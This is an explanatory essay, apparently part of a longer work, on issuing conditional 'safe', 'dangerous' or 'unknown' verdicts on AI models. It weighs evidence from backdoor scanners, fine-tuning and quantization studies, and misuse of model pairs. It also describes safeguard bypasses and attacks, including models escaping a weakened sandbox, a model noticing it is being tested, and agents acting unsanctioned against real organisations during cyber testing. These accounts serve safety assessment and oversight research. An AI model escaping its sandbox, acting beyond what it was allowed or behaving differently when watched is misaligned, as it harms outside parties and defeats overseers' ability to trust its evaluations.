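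The value of a clean result depends on whether the tool could have found the problem. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a downloaded model has a fixed-phrase backdoor like the ones in Microsoft's test. If the scanner misses 12% of these and never flags a clean model, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 1.3%. If she is worried about poisoning tied to a task, a clean scan should hardly change her estimate, because the scanner missed all 18 models of that kind. She should therefore report what the scan looked for along with its result.

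A positive result can be useful even if nobody understands the mechanism. Khilar used the method to find the trigger word in six backdoored models, then deleted that word from every prompt. This cut the backdoors' success rate from 100% to an average of 5%, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. The filter sits outside the weights, and whether it is acceptable depends on the deployment, since a dental practice could do without the word "ledger" more easily than a bank could. Khilar also tried editing the weights to ignore the word, which cut the success rate to 10%. The edit is slightly less effective, but it is kept whenever the weights are copied, while the filter has to be installed in each deployment.

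## Whether a verdict survives changes to the model

An edit to the weights goes wherever the file goes, but only until somebody edits the file again. The inspector's verdict applies to the weights she examined, which may not be the ones that run. A customer may train the model further on his own letters, or a phone maker may compress it into a smaller file. Her verdict can fail even if the weights stay the same, if people start using the model together with another one.

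### Every model within reach

A company that keeps its weights private controls most of these changes and can test again after each one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends re-testing after any material change to the training data, architecture, tools or the way the developer releases the model. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

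The developer of an open-weight model can't control what happens to it after release. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall released weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. Hardly any capable model could therefore meet the standard "safe after any modification", which makes it as useless as "safe in every possible context".

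The inspector can solve both problems in the same way, by stating a limit. Let b be a budget, meaning the money, computing time, data and expertise that somebody might spend on changing the model. Let R(w, b) be the set of all models that people could make from the weights w within that budget, including w itself. Then:

A model w is **safe within budget b** if P(H | w′, c) is at most ε for every model w′ in R(w, b) and every context c in C.

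With a budget of zero, R(w, b) contains only w, and the definition is the same as "safe everywhere". A bigger budget can only add models to the set. A model that is safe within a budget of $100,000 is therefore also safe within $1,000, but the reverse may not hold. If the budget is large enough to train a comparable model from scratch, the set includes models built without w, and the verdict would be the same for any starting file, even an empty one. The inspector learns something about w only if the budget is smaller than the cost of getting an equally dangerous model another way, which is another reason to compare a new model with those that people can already download.

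Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups who might modify a model, and an inspector could set the budget to match any of them. Ordinary users rely on tools that other people have made, skilled developers have a single powerful machine, professional teams can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors have money and computing power comparable to the original developer's. Most people who download a model are probably ordinary users, but they can also download a modified version that a professional team has published. The inspector should therefore choose the budget of the most capable group that is likely to share its work.

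For this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to assess the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. They leave out loss-of-control risks, saying there is no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse than closed release. That reason is weak because a company can replace a closed model for everyone at once if it turns out to have a dangerous propensity, but fixes to an open model, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, reach only the people who choose to install them.

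Nobody can test every model in R(w, b), so evaluators fine-tune a few versions to be as dangerous as they can make them, and test those. The results give a lower bound on how dangerous the worst version is, because somebody else may find a more effective modification. A reassuring result therefore means only that the evaluators failed to make the model dangerous with the budget they had. Tse and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as upper bounds on what someone could extract from the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating the worst case as an unsolved problem.

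Few developers have published even that much. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported such tests before release. The American company Thinking Machines has since reported one for its Inkling and Inkling-Small models. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model. The company therefore trained versions that would comply with harmful requests and tested them on tasks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It found that these versions performed comparably to existing open models.

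The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. This verdict is about marginal risk and could be true even if the existing open models were dangerous. The post doesn't say how much the company spent on the modified versions, so readers can't tell which budget the result covers.

People can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can do this. For example, a dental practice that trained its assistant on old letters to patients might make it less cautious. Even a verdict meant only for honest customers therefore needs to state how much fine-tuning it covers.

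### Copies at lower precision

People who run a model on their own hardware often use a compressed copy. The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. A 4-bit copy allows each weight only sixteen possible values and takes up about a quarter of the original's space.

This can change a model's behaviour. For example, suppose the sixteen values run from −0.75 to 0.75 in steps of 0.1, and a tiny model refuses a request if the sum of three weights is above zero.

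| | Original | Rounded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.04 |
| Second weight | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| Third weight | −0.61 | −0.65 | −0.04 |
| Total | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.11 |

No weight moves by more than 0.04, but all three move in the same direction, so the model now complies instead of refusing. If the weights were 0.31, 0.22 and −0.59, rounding would change the total from −0.06 to 0.05, and the model would refuse instead of complying. A real model has billions of weights and many of the rounding errors cancel out, but those that remain can still make the model comply with requests it only just refused before.

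Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization shifted the safety behaviour of small chat models in both directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of manipulative prompts at full precision and 34.8% as a 4-bit copy. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests worded in the same manipulative style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In a different test of how easily a model's refusals give way, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% after quantization. A third model showed no significant change.

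The 8-bit copies, which are larger and more precise, showed no significant change in their overall rates either. But even at 8 bits, 3% to 10% of the verdicts on individual replies changed in one of the tests, with about as many changing in each direction. The overall rate is therefore a better basis for comparing a copy with its original than a few striking examples.

Kaya also changed the weights randomly, by amounts as large as the rounding errors. On average these changes had almost no effect, so the direction of each model's shift depended on its particular rounding errors. Another common 4-bit format shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5. Kaya concludes that people have to compare each compressed copy with its original.

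In practice, people often check only that a compressed copy still writes well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and compression. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by between 12 and 68 percentage points. One of the nine was a copy of Llama-3.2-3B made with a method called AWQ, whose refusal rate fell by 23 points. Kaya also tested an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B and found no significant change. The two researchers used different prompts and different copies, so both results may be right. If they are, the names of the model and the method are not enough to identify what an inspector has passed.

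Kadadekar tried four transparency tools that measure a model's internals, but none helped much to identify the dangerous copies. One compared the pattern of activity that goes with refusing in each compressed copy and its original. On a scale where 1 means identical, every copy scored above 0.97, including copies that had lost most of their refusals.

Both studies used models with at most about seven billion parameters. The largest models may react differently, but compression matters for them too. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, Amazon released Ergo, its new open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, at three levels of precision. The default 4-bit version needs four graphics processors, while the full-precision version needs 16. Most people who run Ergo themselves will probably choose the 4-bit version, so its safety matters most.

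Compression can also trigger hidden sabotage. Kaya cites earlier researchers who built models that behaved well at full precision and misbehaved only after their weights were rounded. Since anyone can compress a model with a single command, compressed copies belong to R(w, b) for almost any budget above zero.

### Two models that each pass

An inspector might correctly pass two models and still find that people do harm by using them together. The logical form is:

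safe(A) and safe(B) do not imply safe(A with B)

Many harmful tasks require both skill and willingness. Suppose model A has the skill but refuses, model B is willing but not skilled enough, and each has at most an ε chance of causing harm alone. If the pair could cause harm only when one of them would have caused it alone, the chance would be at most 2ε. But someone could also use A for a difficult part that looks innocent and B for the rest. Testing A and B separately puts no limit on how often that works.

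*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave the first demonstration that models that are safe alone can be misused together. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together wrote a program with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of attempts, while neither succeeded in more than about 3% alone. Another language model graded the answers, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some other weak models in the study succeeded fairly often alone, so pairs that include them are poorer examples of two safe models failing together.

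This result weakens one reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing argument. The reply is that a criminal who splits a job into innocent-looking pieces still has to put them back together, but a second model might do that for him.

A verdict can also go out of date without any change to the weights, because the other model is part of the context c. The inspector therefore has to say which other models her context class includes. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt want developers to keep testing combinations of models for as long as a model is in use, because any new release could create a dangerous combination. The inspector can limit her verdict to models available on the day she signs it, but a dentist who relies on it next year will be using his assistant when different models are available.

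In a January 2026 follow-up, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues combined two of these problems. They used a safeguarded frontier model to make an open model better at hazardous chemistry, without asking the frontier model for anything dangerous. This closed about 40% of the capability gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model, and the effect was larger with more capable frontier models. So R(w, b) can grow for an open model because another company has released a better closed one, and someone who inspected only the open model's file could not detect this.

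### Leaving the knowledge out

Training a model to refuse usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, where further training can make it usable again. If the model never learned the material, someone has to teach it from scratch. Leaving hazardous text out of the training data is therefore the strongest attempt so far to make safety a property of the weights.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same architecture, but the researchers removed different amounts of text related to biological threats:

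1. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology.
2. For the strictly filtered model, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, which were between 8% and 9% of the total.
3. For a more lightly filtered model, they did the same in the main part of training. In a shorter final phase, a small classifier read the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless, so that only about 5% were lost.

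The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

To measure the effect, they used a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that scored each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their unrelated abilities showed no decline.

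The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, but the models still substantially resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models with safeguards added after the main training withstood less than a tenth as much. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those later safeguards but didn't restore the filtered knowledge. A customer who fine-tunes a filtered model is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

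An inspector could include these figures in a verdict as a budget, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the budget is not large. Someone who can run 100 steps of training can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good data may be the greater obstacle, since the datasets and tests they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous data might be harder to assemble, but they did not study how much of it an attacker would need.

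A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer to each question. A second safeguard, which disrupted the models' processing of such material, made them worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards withstood further training together with information supplied in the prompt.

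This is the same difficulty as with the hacking manual that Sharkey and colleagues described, because the system can draw on more than its weights. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a document with a search tool, a person could have used the tool too, so the model may add little. That is convincing when the person only needs a simple fact, but less so when a beginner has the document and needs help understanding and applying it.

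Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. It can remove precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it has not reliably removed toxic language or the willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such propensities don't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering may help with Filan's question of whether a system can cause a catastrophe, but much less with whether it would try.

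The results are mixed even for knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computers is to defending them. Thinking Machines is interested in filtering but warns that a capable model might work out the missing material by reasoning. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too small and weak to show whether a more capable model could do this.

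### Limits that hold in every context

Filtering is one way to remove a capability regardless of how the customer intends to use the model. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment often depends on context, because an answer appropriate in a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control would instead set hard limits, such as never giving detailed operational guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whoever asks and whatever reason they give.

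This would make the inspector's work easier, because she can check a limit without knowing the customer if it applies in every context. Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish between suppressing a capability and removing it. She can use the budget to test which has happened, since a capability that comes back after a little further training was probably only suppressed.

But they use "capability control" broadly, to cover the training data, changes to the weights, and filters or other restrictions around the finished system. They recommend using all three because each has weaknesses. That is good advice for a company that runs its own service, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters, so the inspector should give such a model credit only for the first two.

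Hard limits also work only where the content reveals the danger, so they are of little use against phishing emails. Instructions for enhancing a pathogen suit them much better, but even there somebody has to decide where ordinary microbiology ends. As Casper and colleagues note, the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones.

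## Issuing a verdict of safe, dangerous or unknown

After an inspector has studied the weights, the deployment and the likely modifications, she will usually still be uncertain. How sure she needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Passing a dangerous deployment is normally much worse than blocking a safe one, so "safe" should require stronger evidence than "dangerous" does. Filan's third answer, "don't know", also has a downside, because people go without a useful product during further testing.

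### The price of each answer

Engineers who built machines to read printed characters had a similar problem, because a machine could either guess at a smudged letter or reject it and leave it to a person. C. K. Chow worked out the best policy in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If every error carries the same penalty, the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 minus the ratio of the rejection penalty to the error penalty. If the rejection penalty is a fifth of the error penalty, that threshold is 80%.

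The inspector's two errors are not equally serious, so she needs a separate threshold for each answer. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that passing a dangerous deployment carries a loss of 1,000, blocking a safe one a loss of 10, and abstaining a loss of 2. Let q be the probability, given everything she knows, that the deployment is dangerous, meaning that the chance of harm exceeds the tolerance ε somewhere in the context class. q is different from the chance of harm itself. If she knew for certain that an agent had a 9.5% chance of causing a data theft and the tolerance was 1%, q would be 100%.

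The expected costs are:

- "Safe" costs 1,000 × q.
- "Dangerous" costs 10 × (1 − q).
- "Unknown" costs 2, whatever q is.

"Safe" has a lower expected loss than "unknown" when 1,000q is less than 2, or q is below 0.2%. "Dangerous" has a lower expected loss than "unknown" when 10(1 − q) is less than 2, or q is above 80%. The inspector should answer "unknown" when q is between 0.2% and 80%.

The same model can get different answers in two deployments:

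| Deployment of the same weights | q | Cost of "safe" | Cost of "dangerous" | Cost of "unknown" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 0.1% | 1 | 9.99 | 2 | Safe |
| With internet access | 5% | 50 | 9.5 | 2 | Unknown |

At a 5% probability of danger, passing the internet deployment has 25 times the expected loss of waiting. If the inspector could answer only "safe" or "dangerous", she would have to switch to "dangerous" at a probability of about 1%, where the expected losses from the two answers, 1,000q and 10(1 − q), are equal. She would then call the internet deployment dangerous while believing that it was probably safe.

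The thresholds are only as reliable as the losses assigned to each outcome. If the loss from a missed danger were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the inspector could answer "safe" only when q was below 0.002%. For harms that could kill thousands of people, the threshold might be so low that no available evidence could show q to be below it, and "unknown" would be the normal answer for a capable model.

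The penalty of 2 also assumes that the model stays out of use while somebody investigates. If the company launches it anyway, "unknown" exposes the public to the same danger as "safe". The inspector should therefore agree in advance on what happens if she abstains. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe until somebody gives a convincing argument that it isn't. Under that default, a verdict of "unknown" keeps the model out of use.

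### Errors and coverage

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies classifiers that can decline to answer. It defines coverage as the share of cases a classifier answers, and examines how the error rate on those cases changes as coverage falls. Filan's question about how often a tool would have to say "don't know" is about coverage.

Suppose an inspector assesses 1,000 deployments. She puts q at 0.1% for 600 of them, 5% for 300, 40% for 60 and 95% for 40. If her probabilities are accurate, three policies would have these results on average:

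| Policy | Coverage | Wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 100% | 324 | 3,830 |
| Abstain between 0.2% and 80% | 64% | 2.6 | 1,340 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0 | 2,000 |

An inspector who always abstains gives no information, but in this example she does less damage than one who never abstains. Nearly all of the 324 wrong answers are safe deployments that the inspector blocks. The first two policies each let through an average of 0.6 dangerous deployments, so abstaining helps here by avoiding false alarms.

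El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that a classifier can sometimes avoid errors completely by answering only when all the rules that fit the examples it has seen agree. This works if one of those rules is correct for every case, and even then the coverage can be zero for some types of problem. An inspector of neural networks can't count on having a correct rule among her candidates, as the uneven results of the TrojAI detectors showed.

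### Two kinds of "unknown"

Suppose a developer hasn't said whether his assistant will have internet access. If the inspector thinks both versions are equally likely, q is 2.55%, the average of 0.1% and 5%, and she should answer "unknown". The question is still ill-posed, so she should ask him about his plans instead of running more tests. If he says "offline", she can answer "safe" right away. If he hasn't decided, she can give him a verdict for each version.

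Now suppose he has said that the assistant will have internet access, and the 5% reflects gaps in the evidence. Then she does need another test. To bring q from 5% to 0.2%, a clean result has to reduce the odds of danger from 1 in 19 to 1 in 499, or by a factor of about 26. If safe deployments always pass the test, it must catch at least 96% of dangerous ones. A test that caught 88%, as Microsoft's scanner did with one type of backdoor, would leave q at about 0.6%, so the verdict would still be "unknown". Two such tests would be enough if they missed dangerous deployments independently, but tests built on the same idea tend to miss the same ones.

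Repeating a test helps even less if the model can tell it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

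The improvement may well be real, but the inspector would need a different kind of evidence to confirm it, such as records of what the model does in ordinary work. If no test is good enough, the developer can change the deployment instead. Removing internet access would bring q back to 0.1%.

The inspector can therefore work in this order:

1. Check that somebody has stated the context class, the harms and the tolerance. If not, answer "unknown: context not specified" and list what is missing.
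2. Estimate q from the evidence, and agree on the costs with the people who will bear them.
3. Answer "safe" or "dangerous" if q is beyond the relevant threshold.
4. Otherwise, answer "unknown: evidence too weak" and name a test or restriction that could change the answer.
5. Record the conditions under which the verdict holds.

She may need more than one round. If each round costs another 2 and she expects to need five, blocking the internet deployment would cost slightly less, at 9.5.

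### What the verdict has to record

A bare "safe" is easy to misuse, because the next reader won't know what it covered. For the dental assistant, a usable record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | The file's hash, a short code that in practice changes if any weight does; no fine-tuned or compressed copies |
| Surrounding system | The instructions, the store of earlier messages and version 3 of the dose filter |
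| Affordances | Reads the calendar and drafts replies; has no internet access; can't send anything until the receptionist approves it |
| Users and scale | Adult patients of up to 1,000 practices; up to 10 million messages a year |
| Harms covered | A serious overdose, with a tolerance of 1% over the year |
| Evidence | The tests and tools, the computing budget, the estimate of q, the costs behind the thresholds, and any signs that the model recognised a test |
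| Changes that reopen the verdict | New weights, instructions, tools or filters; a new type of user; a serious incident; the end of the year |

If the verdict is meant to cover modified copies, the first entry should also state the modification budget.

The computing budget is included because a test that uses little compute can make a model look weaker than it is. A report that a model failed to break in could mean that it failed after ten minutes or after a week. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute says that estimates of a model's cyber risk should always be interpreted in light of the budget used.

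Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* why the record has to cover so much besides the weights. A company can leave the weights unchanged but enable a tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model, which they call configuration drift. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. This is better than a fixed expiry date, since a verdict could become misleading within days, but it works only if somebody monitors the assumptions.

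An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on its configuration. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for most of this activity, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol for the rest. The institute says neither model is commercially available in the configuration it tested, and that its own design choices were partly responsible for the incident.

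Failures in 8% of runs are ample grounds for a verdict of "dangerous" for that arrangement. They are weaker evidence that the same weights are dangerous behind a company's usual filters, but still evidence, because some of the agents' behavior must have come from the models.

### Driving domains and safety cases

Carmakers already issue conditional verdicts when they state a self-driving car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. A taxi company might limit its driverless cars to certain streets in one city and keep them off the road when it snows. Under a standard from SAE International, an engineering association, a highly automated car should be able to stop safely if it is about to leave its domain.

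A context class sets similar limits for an AI model, but they are harder to enforce. A self-driving car's sensors can detect snow, but a language model may have no way to detect whether a receptionist reads its drafts. The surrounding software has to check instead, for example by blocking the assistant from starting if the dose filter doesn't respond. People also deliberately try to get models to operate outside their intended uses, which few people do with self-driving taxis.

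An operational design domain states where a verdict applies. A safety case must also justify the verdict. Buhl and colleagues list four components: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which they hold. Their example is an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use online. Its developer has to show that the chance of it causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million per year. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and software, plus a certain amount of further training. If the model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

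The objective is precise, but no test could measure a probability that small. The example therefore relies on an argument from inability. Experts choose "red lines" for the system's capabilities, and tests check that it hasn't crossed them, so the conclusion is no more certain than the choice of red lines. Buhl and colleagues say they don't claim such a case would be enough even for near-term systems.

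Safety engineers have more general doubts about how AI researchers borrowed the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that safety cases from the alignment community mostly defend a finished system at the moment of deployment, whereas traditional safety cases start during design and continue until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They warn that a case written only at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

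They also object to the structure of some of these cases. One attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new types of cyberattack, without arguing why the evidence is enough. Their own outline covers two hazards, deceptive models and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, a case would describe what the developers did during development, at deployment and afterwards. The outline has placeholders such as "X%" where the results would go, so it shows how to organise a case but not whether anyone could complete one.

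The criticism matters for an inspector who has only a file of weights, because she can't tell from the file how carefully the developer made it. She should ask for the training records. They would help most with questions such as whether the developer filtered out hazardous text, and much less with questions about the model's propensities. Aircraft engineers have well-tested theories of how a design decision affects a wing's strength, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how a training decision affects a model's character. Evidence of a careful process therefore can't yet count for as much as it does in aviation.

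Nobody has shown conclusively that safety cases work, even in the industries that have used them for decades. Buhl and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence that they work, citing research led by Ibrahim Habli, one of the three critics, though most practitioners think they are effective. The best reason to write one may be that other people can look for flaws in an explicit argument.

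### How far to trust the inspector

Two inspectors could both write "safe" after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Typical length | Main access and methods | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Testing several versions of a system from outside, with some private information | Achievable |
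| 2, moderate | Months or more | Partial access to the system's internals, internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Years | Full access to models, with authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Verification that could detect active deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

They recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The levels describe the audit, not the model, so an auditor could in principle conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible.

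Filan's inspector doesn't fit on this scale. She has the weights, and auditors get full access to models only at level 3, but she may lack the organisation chart and staff interviews they get at level 1. Brundage and colleagues would say she risks an "abstraction error", or drawing a conclusion about the whole from one part. She could be right about the weights she examined while the company runs another model with fewer safeguards, or gives its own staff a version with wider permissions. A customer who uses the model over the internet can't check that it is the one she examined. At level 2, auditors would look for statistical signatures to confirm that the audited and deployed models match.

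### An institute that won't say "safe"

The UK was the first country to set up a state body for testing advanced AI, the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any particular system as "safe", and that the institute would not be responsible for decisions to release models. The institute repeated this in February 2024 and added that its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

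The body, now called the AI Security Institute, holds much the same position on certification. In a post about outside evaluators, it says the science seems "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. On its home page, it describes its work as researching what advanced AI can do and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks.

This restraint seems right for a general verdict on a capable model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the safeguards of every system the institute tested could be bypassed. Between model generations, the time its experts needed to find a general method of doing so rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. A conditional verdict could express this progress by stating how long the safeguards withstood a given team, while an unconditional "safe" would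 hide both the progress and the remaining weakness.

But if the institute never says "safe", a hospital can't tell whether a low-risk tool did well or badly. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the UK approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance of safety. It called for context-specific evaluations, carried out with sector regulators, and for new legal powers. These evaluations could support a verdict of "safe" for a particular use without anyone having to certify the model for every use.

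The legal powers matter because the institute still can't demand a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on companies' goodwill. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute wrote in September that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security lists the institute among those that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. For British testers, Mythos 5.1 was an "unknown" that better science could not have resolved, because they didn't have the model.

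### The same weights under two names

Anthropic has gone further than the UK institute by using the word "safe" for a release. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5, which it said it had "made safe for general use", and Claude Mythos 5, which it restricted to a small group of vetted partners. In the system card, the report that accompanied the release, Anthropic (2026) says that Fable has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the November versions are also one underlying model.

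The difference is in the surrounding system. Fable runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and biology. When a request triggers a classifier in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks in tests that made no attempt to evade them. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no general way round the classifiers in over 1,000 hours, though the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

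The fallback also makes false alarms less harmful to legitimate customers. A customer whose harmless request is flagged gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal, so Anthropic can set the classifier to trigger on weaker suspicion.

So the same weights received two different decisions about who may use them, and neither was a mistake. Fable is clearly the safer release against misuse by strangers, but it is less clear which release is safer against harm from the model's own propensities. Anthropic says that Fable's alignment will be similar to Mythos's because the model is the same. It also says that general release opens new routes to harm, since the model could undermine research at other AI companies or decisions within major governments. The classifiers screen for dangerous subjects, so they could miss subtly bad advice to a minister that doesn't mention any.

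The verdict on Fable also depends on Anthropic keeping the weights secure. Anthropic thinks a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't currently believe that such states are prioritizing this.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, from September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A verdict should change like this when new evidence appears, but "low" and "very low" are too vague for a reader to tell how much changed. The June card's summary said "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match the main text. The mismatch would have been much easier to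 notice if both places had given a figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about the November card, asking what number would make Anthropic decide that a model had crossed one of its risk thresholds.

### Developers who choose an easy context

A developer who chooses the context for a verdict can choose a favourable one. The developer could request a verdict on the model as an offline summariser, receive an accurate "safe", and then advertise the model as independently certified while selling it as an agent with internet access. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem within companies, which they call portfolio blindness, where an auditor may examine the most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one.

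The solution is to stop the developer from setting the context class alone. Rules could require every verdict to cover ordinary use, reasonably foreseeable misuse, use inside the company, and theft of the weights. A required class like this makes a difference even when the intended deployment looks harmless. Suppose q is 0.1% for the offline summariser as planned. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that somebody steals the weights, and a 50% chance that the stolen copy would be dangerous in the thief's hands. Then:

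q = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%

The verdict changes from "safe" to "unknown", although the summariser itself has not changed. To restore the "safe" verdict, the developer would have to reduce the chance of theft to about 0.2%. This gives him a reason to spend money on security, which a verdict on the summariser alone would not have done.

If the class has to cover only what is foreseeable, it won't grow without limit, but people will disagree about what is foreseeable. A break-in by a criminal gang is foreseeable for any valuable file. A determined attack by a foreign intelligence service may be foreseeable for Mythos but far-fetched for a dental assistant built on a small model that anyone can already download.

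Somebody also needs the authority to require a broad assessment. Brundage and colleagues want a body to accredit auditors and hold them accountable, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Without such rules, a developer can refuse the broad assessment and publish only the narrow one. Customers can still protect themselves to some extent by reading the conditions attached to a verdict. If the verdict on the dental assistant assumes that a receptionist approves every reply, a dentist without a receptionist can see that it doesn't apply.
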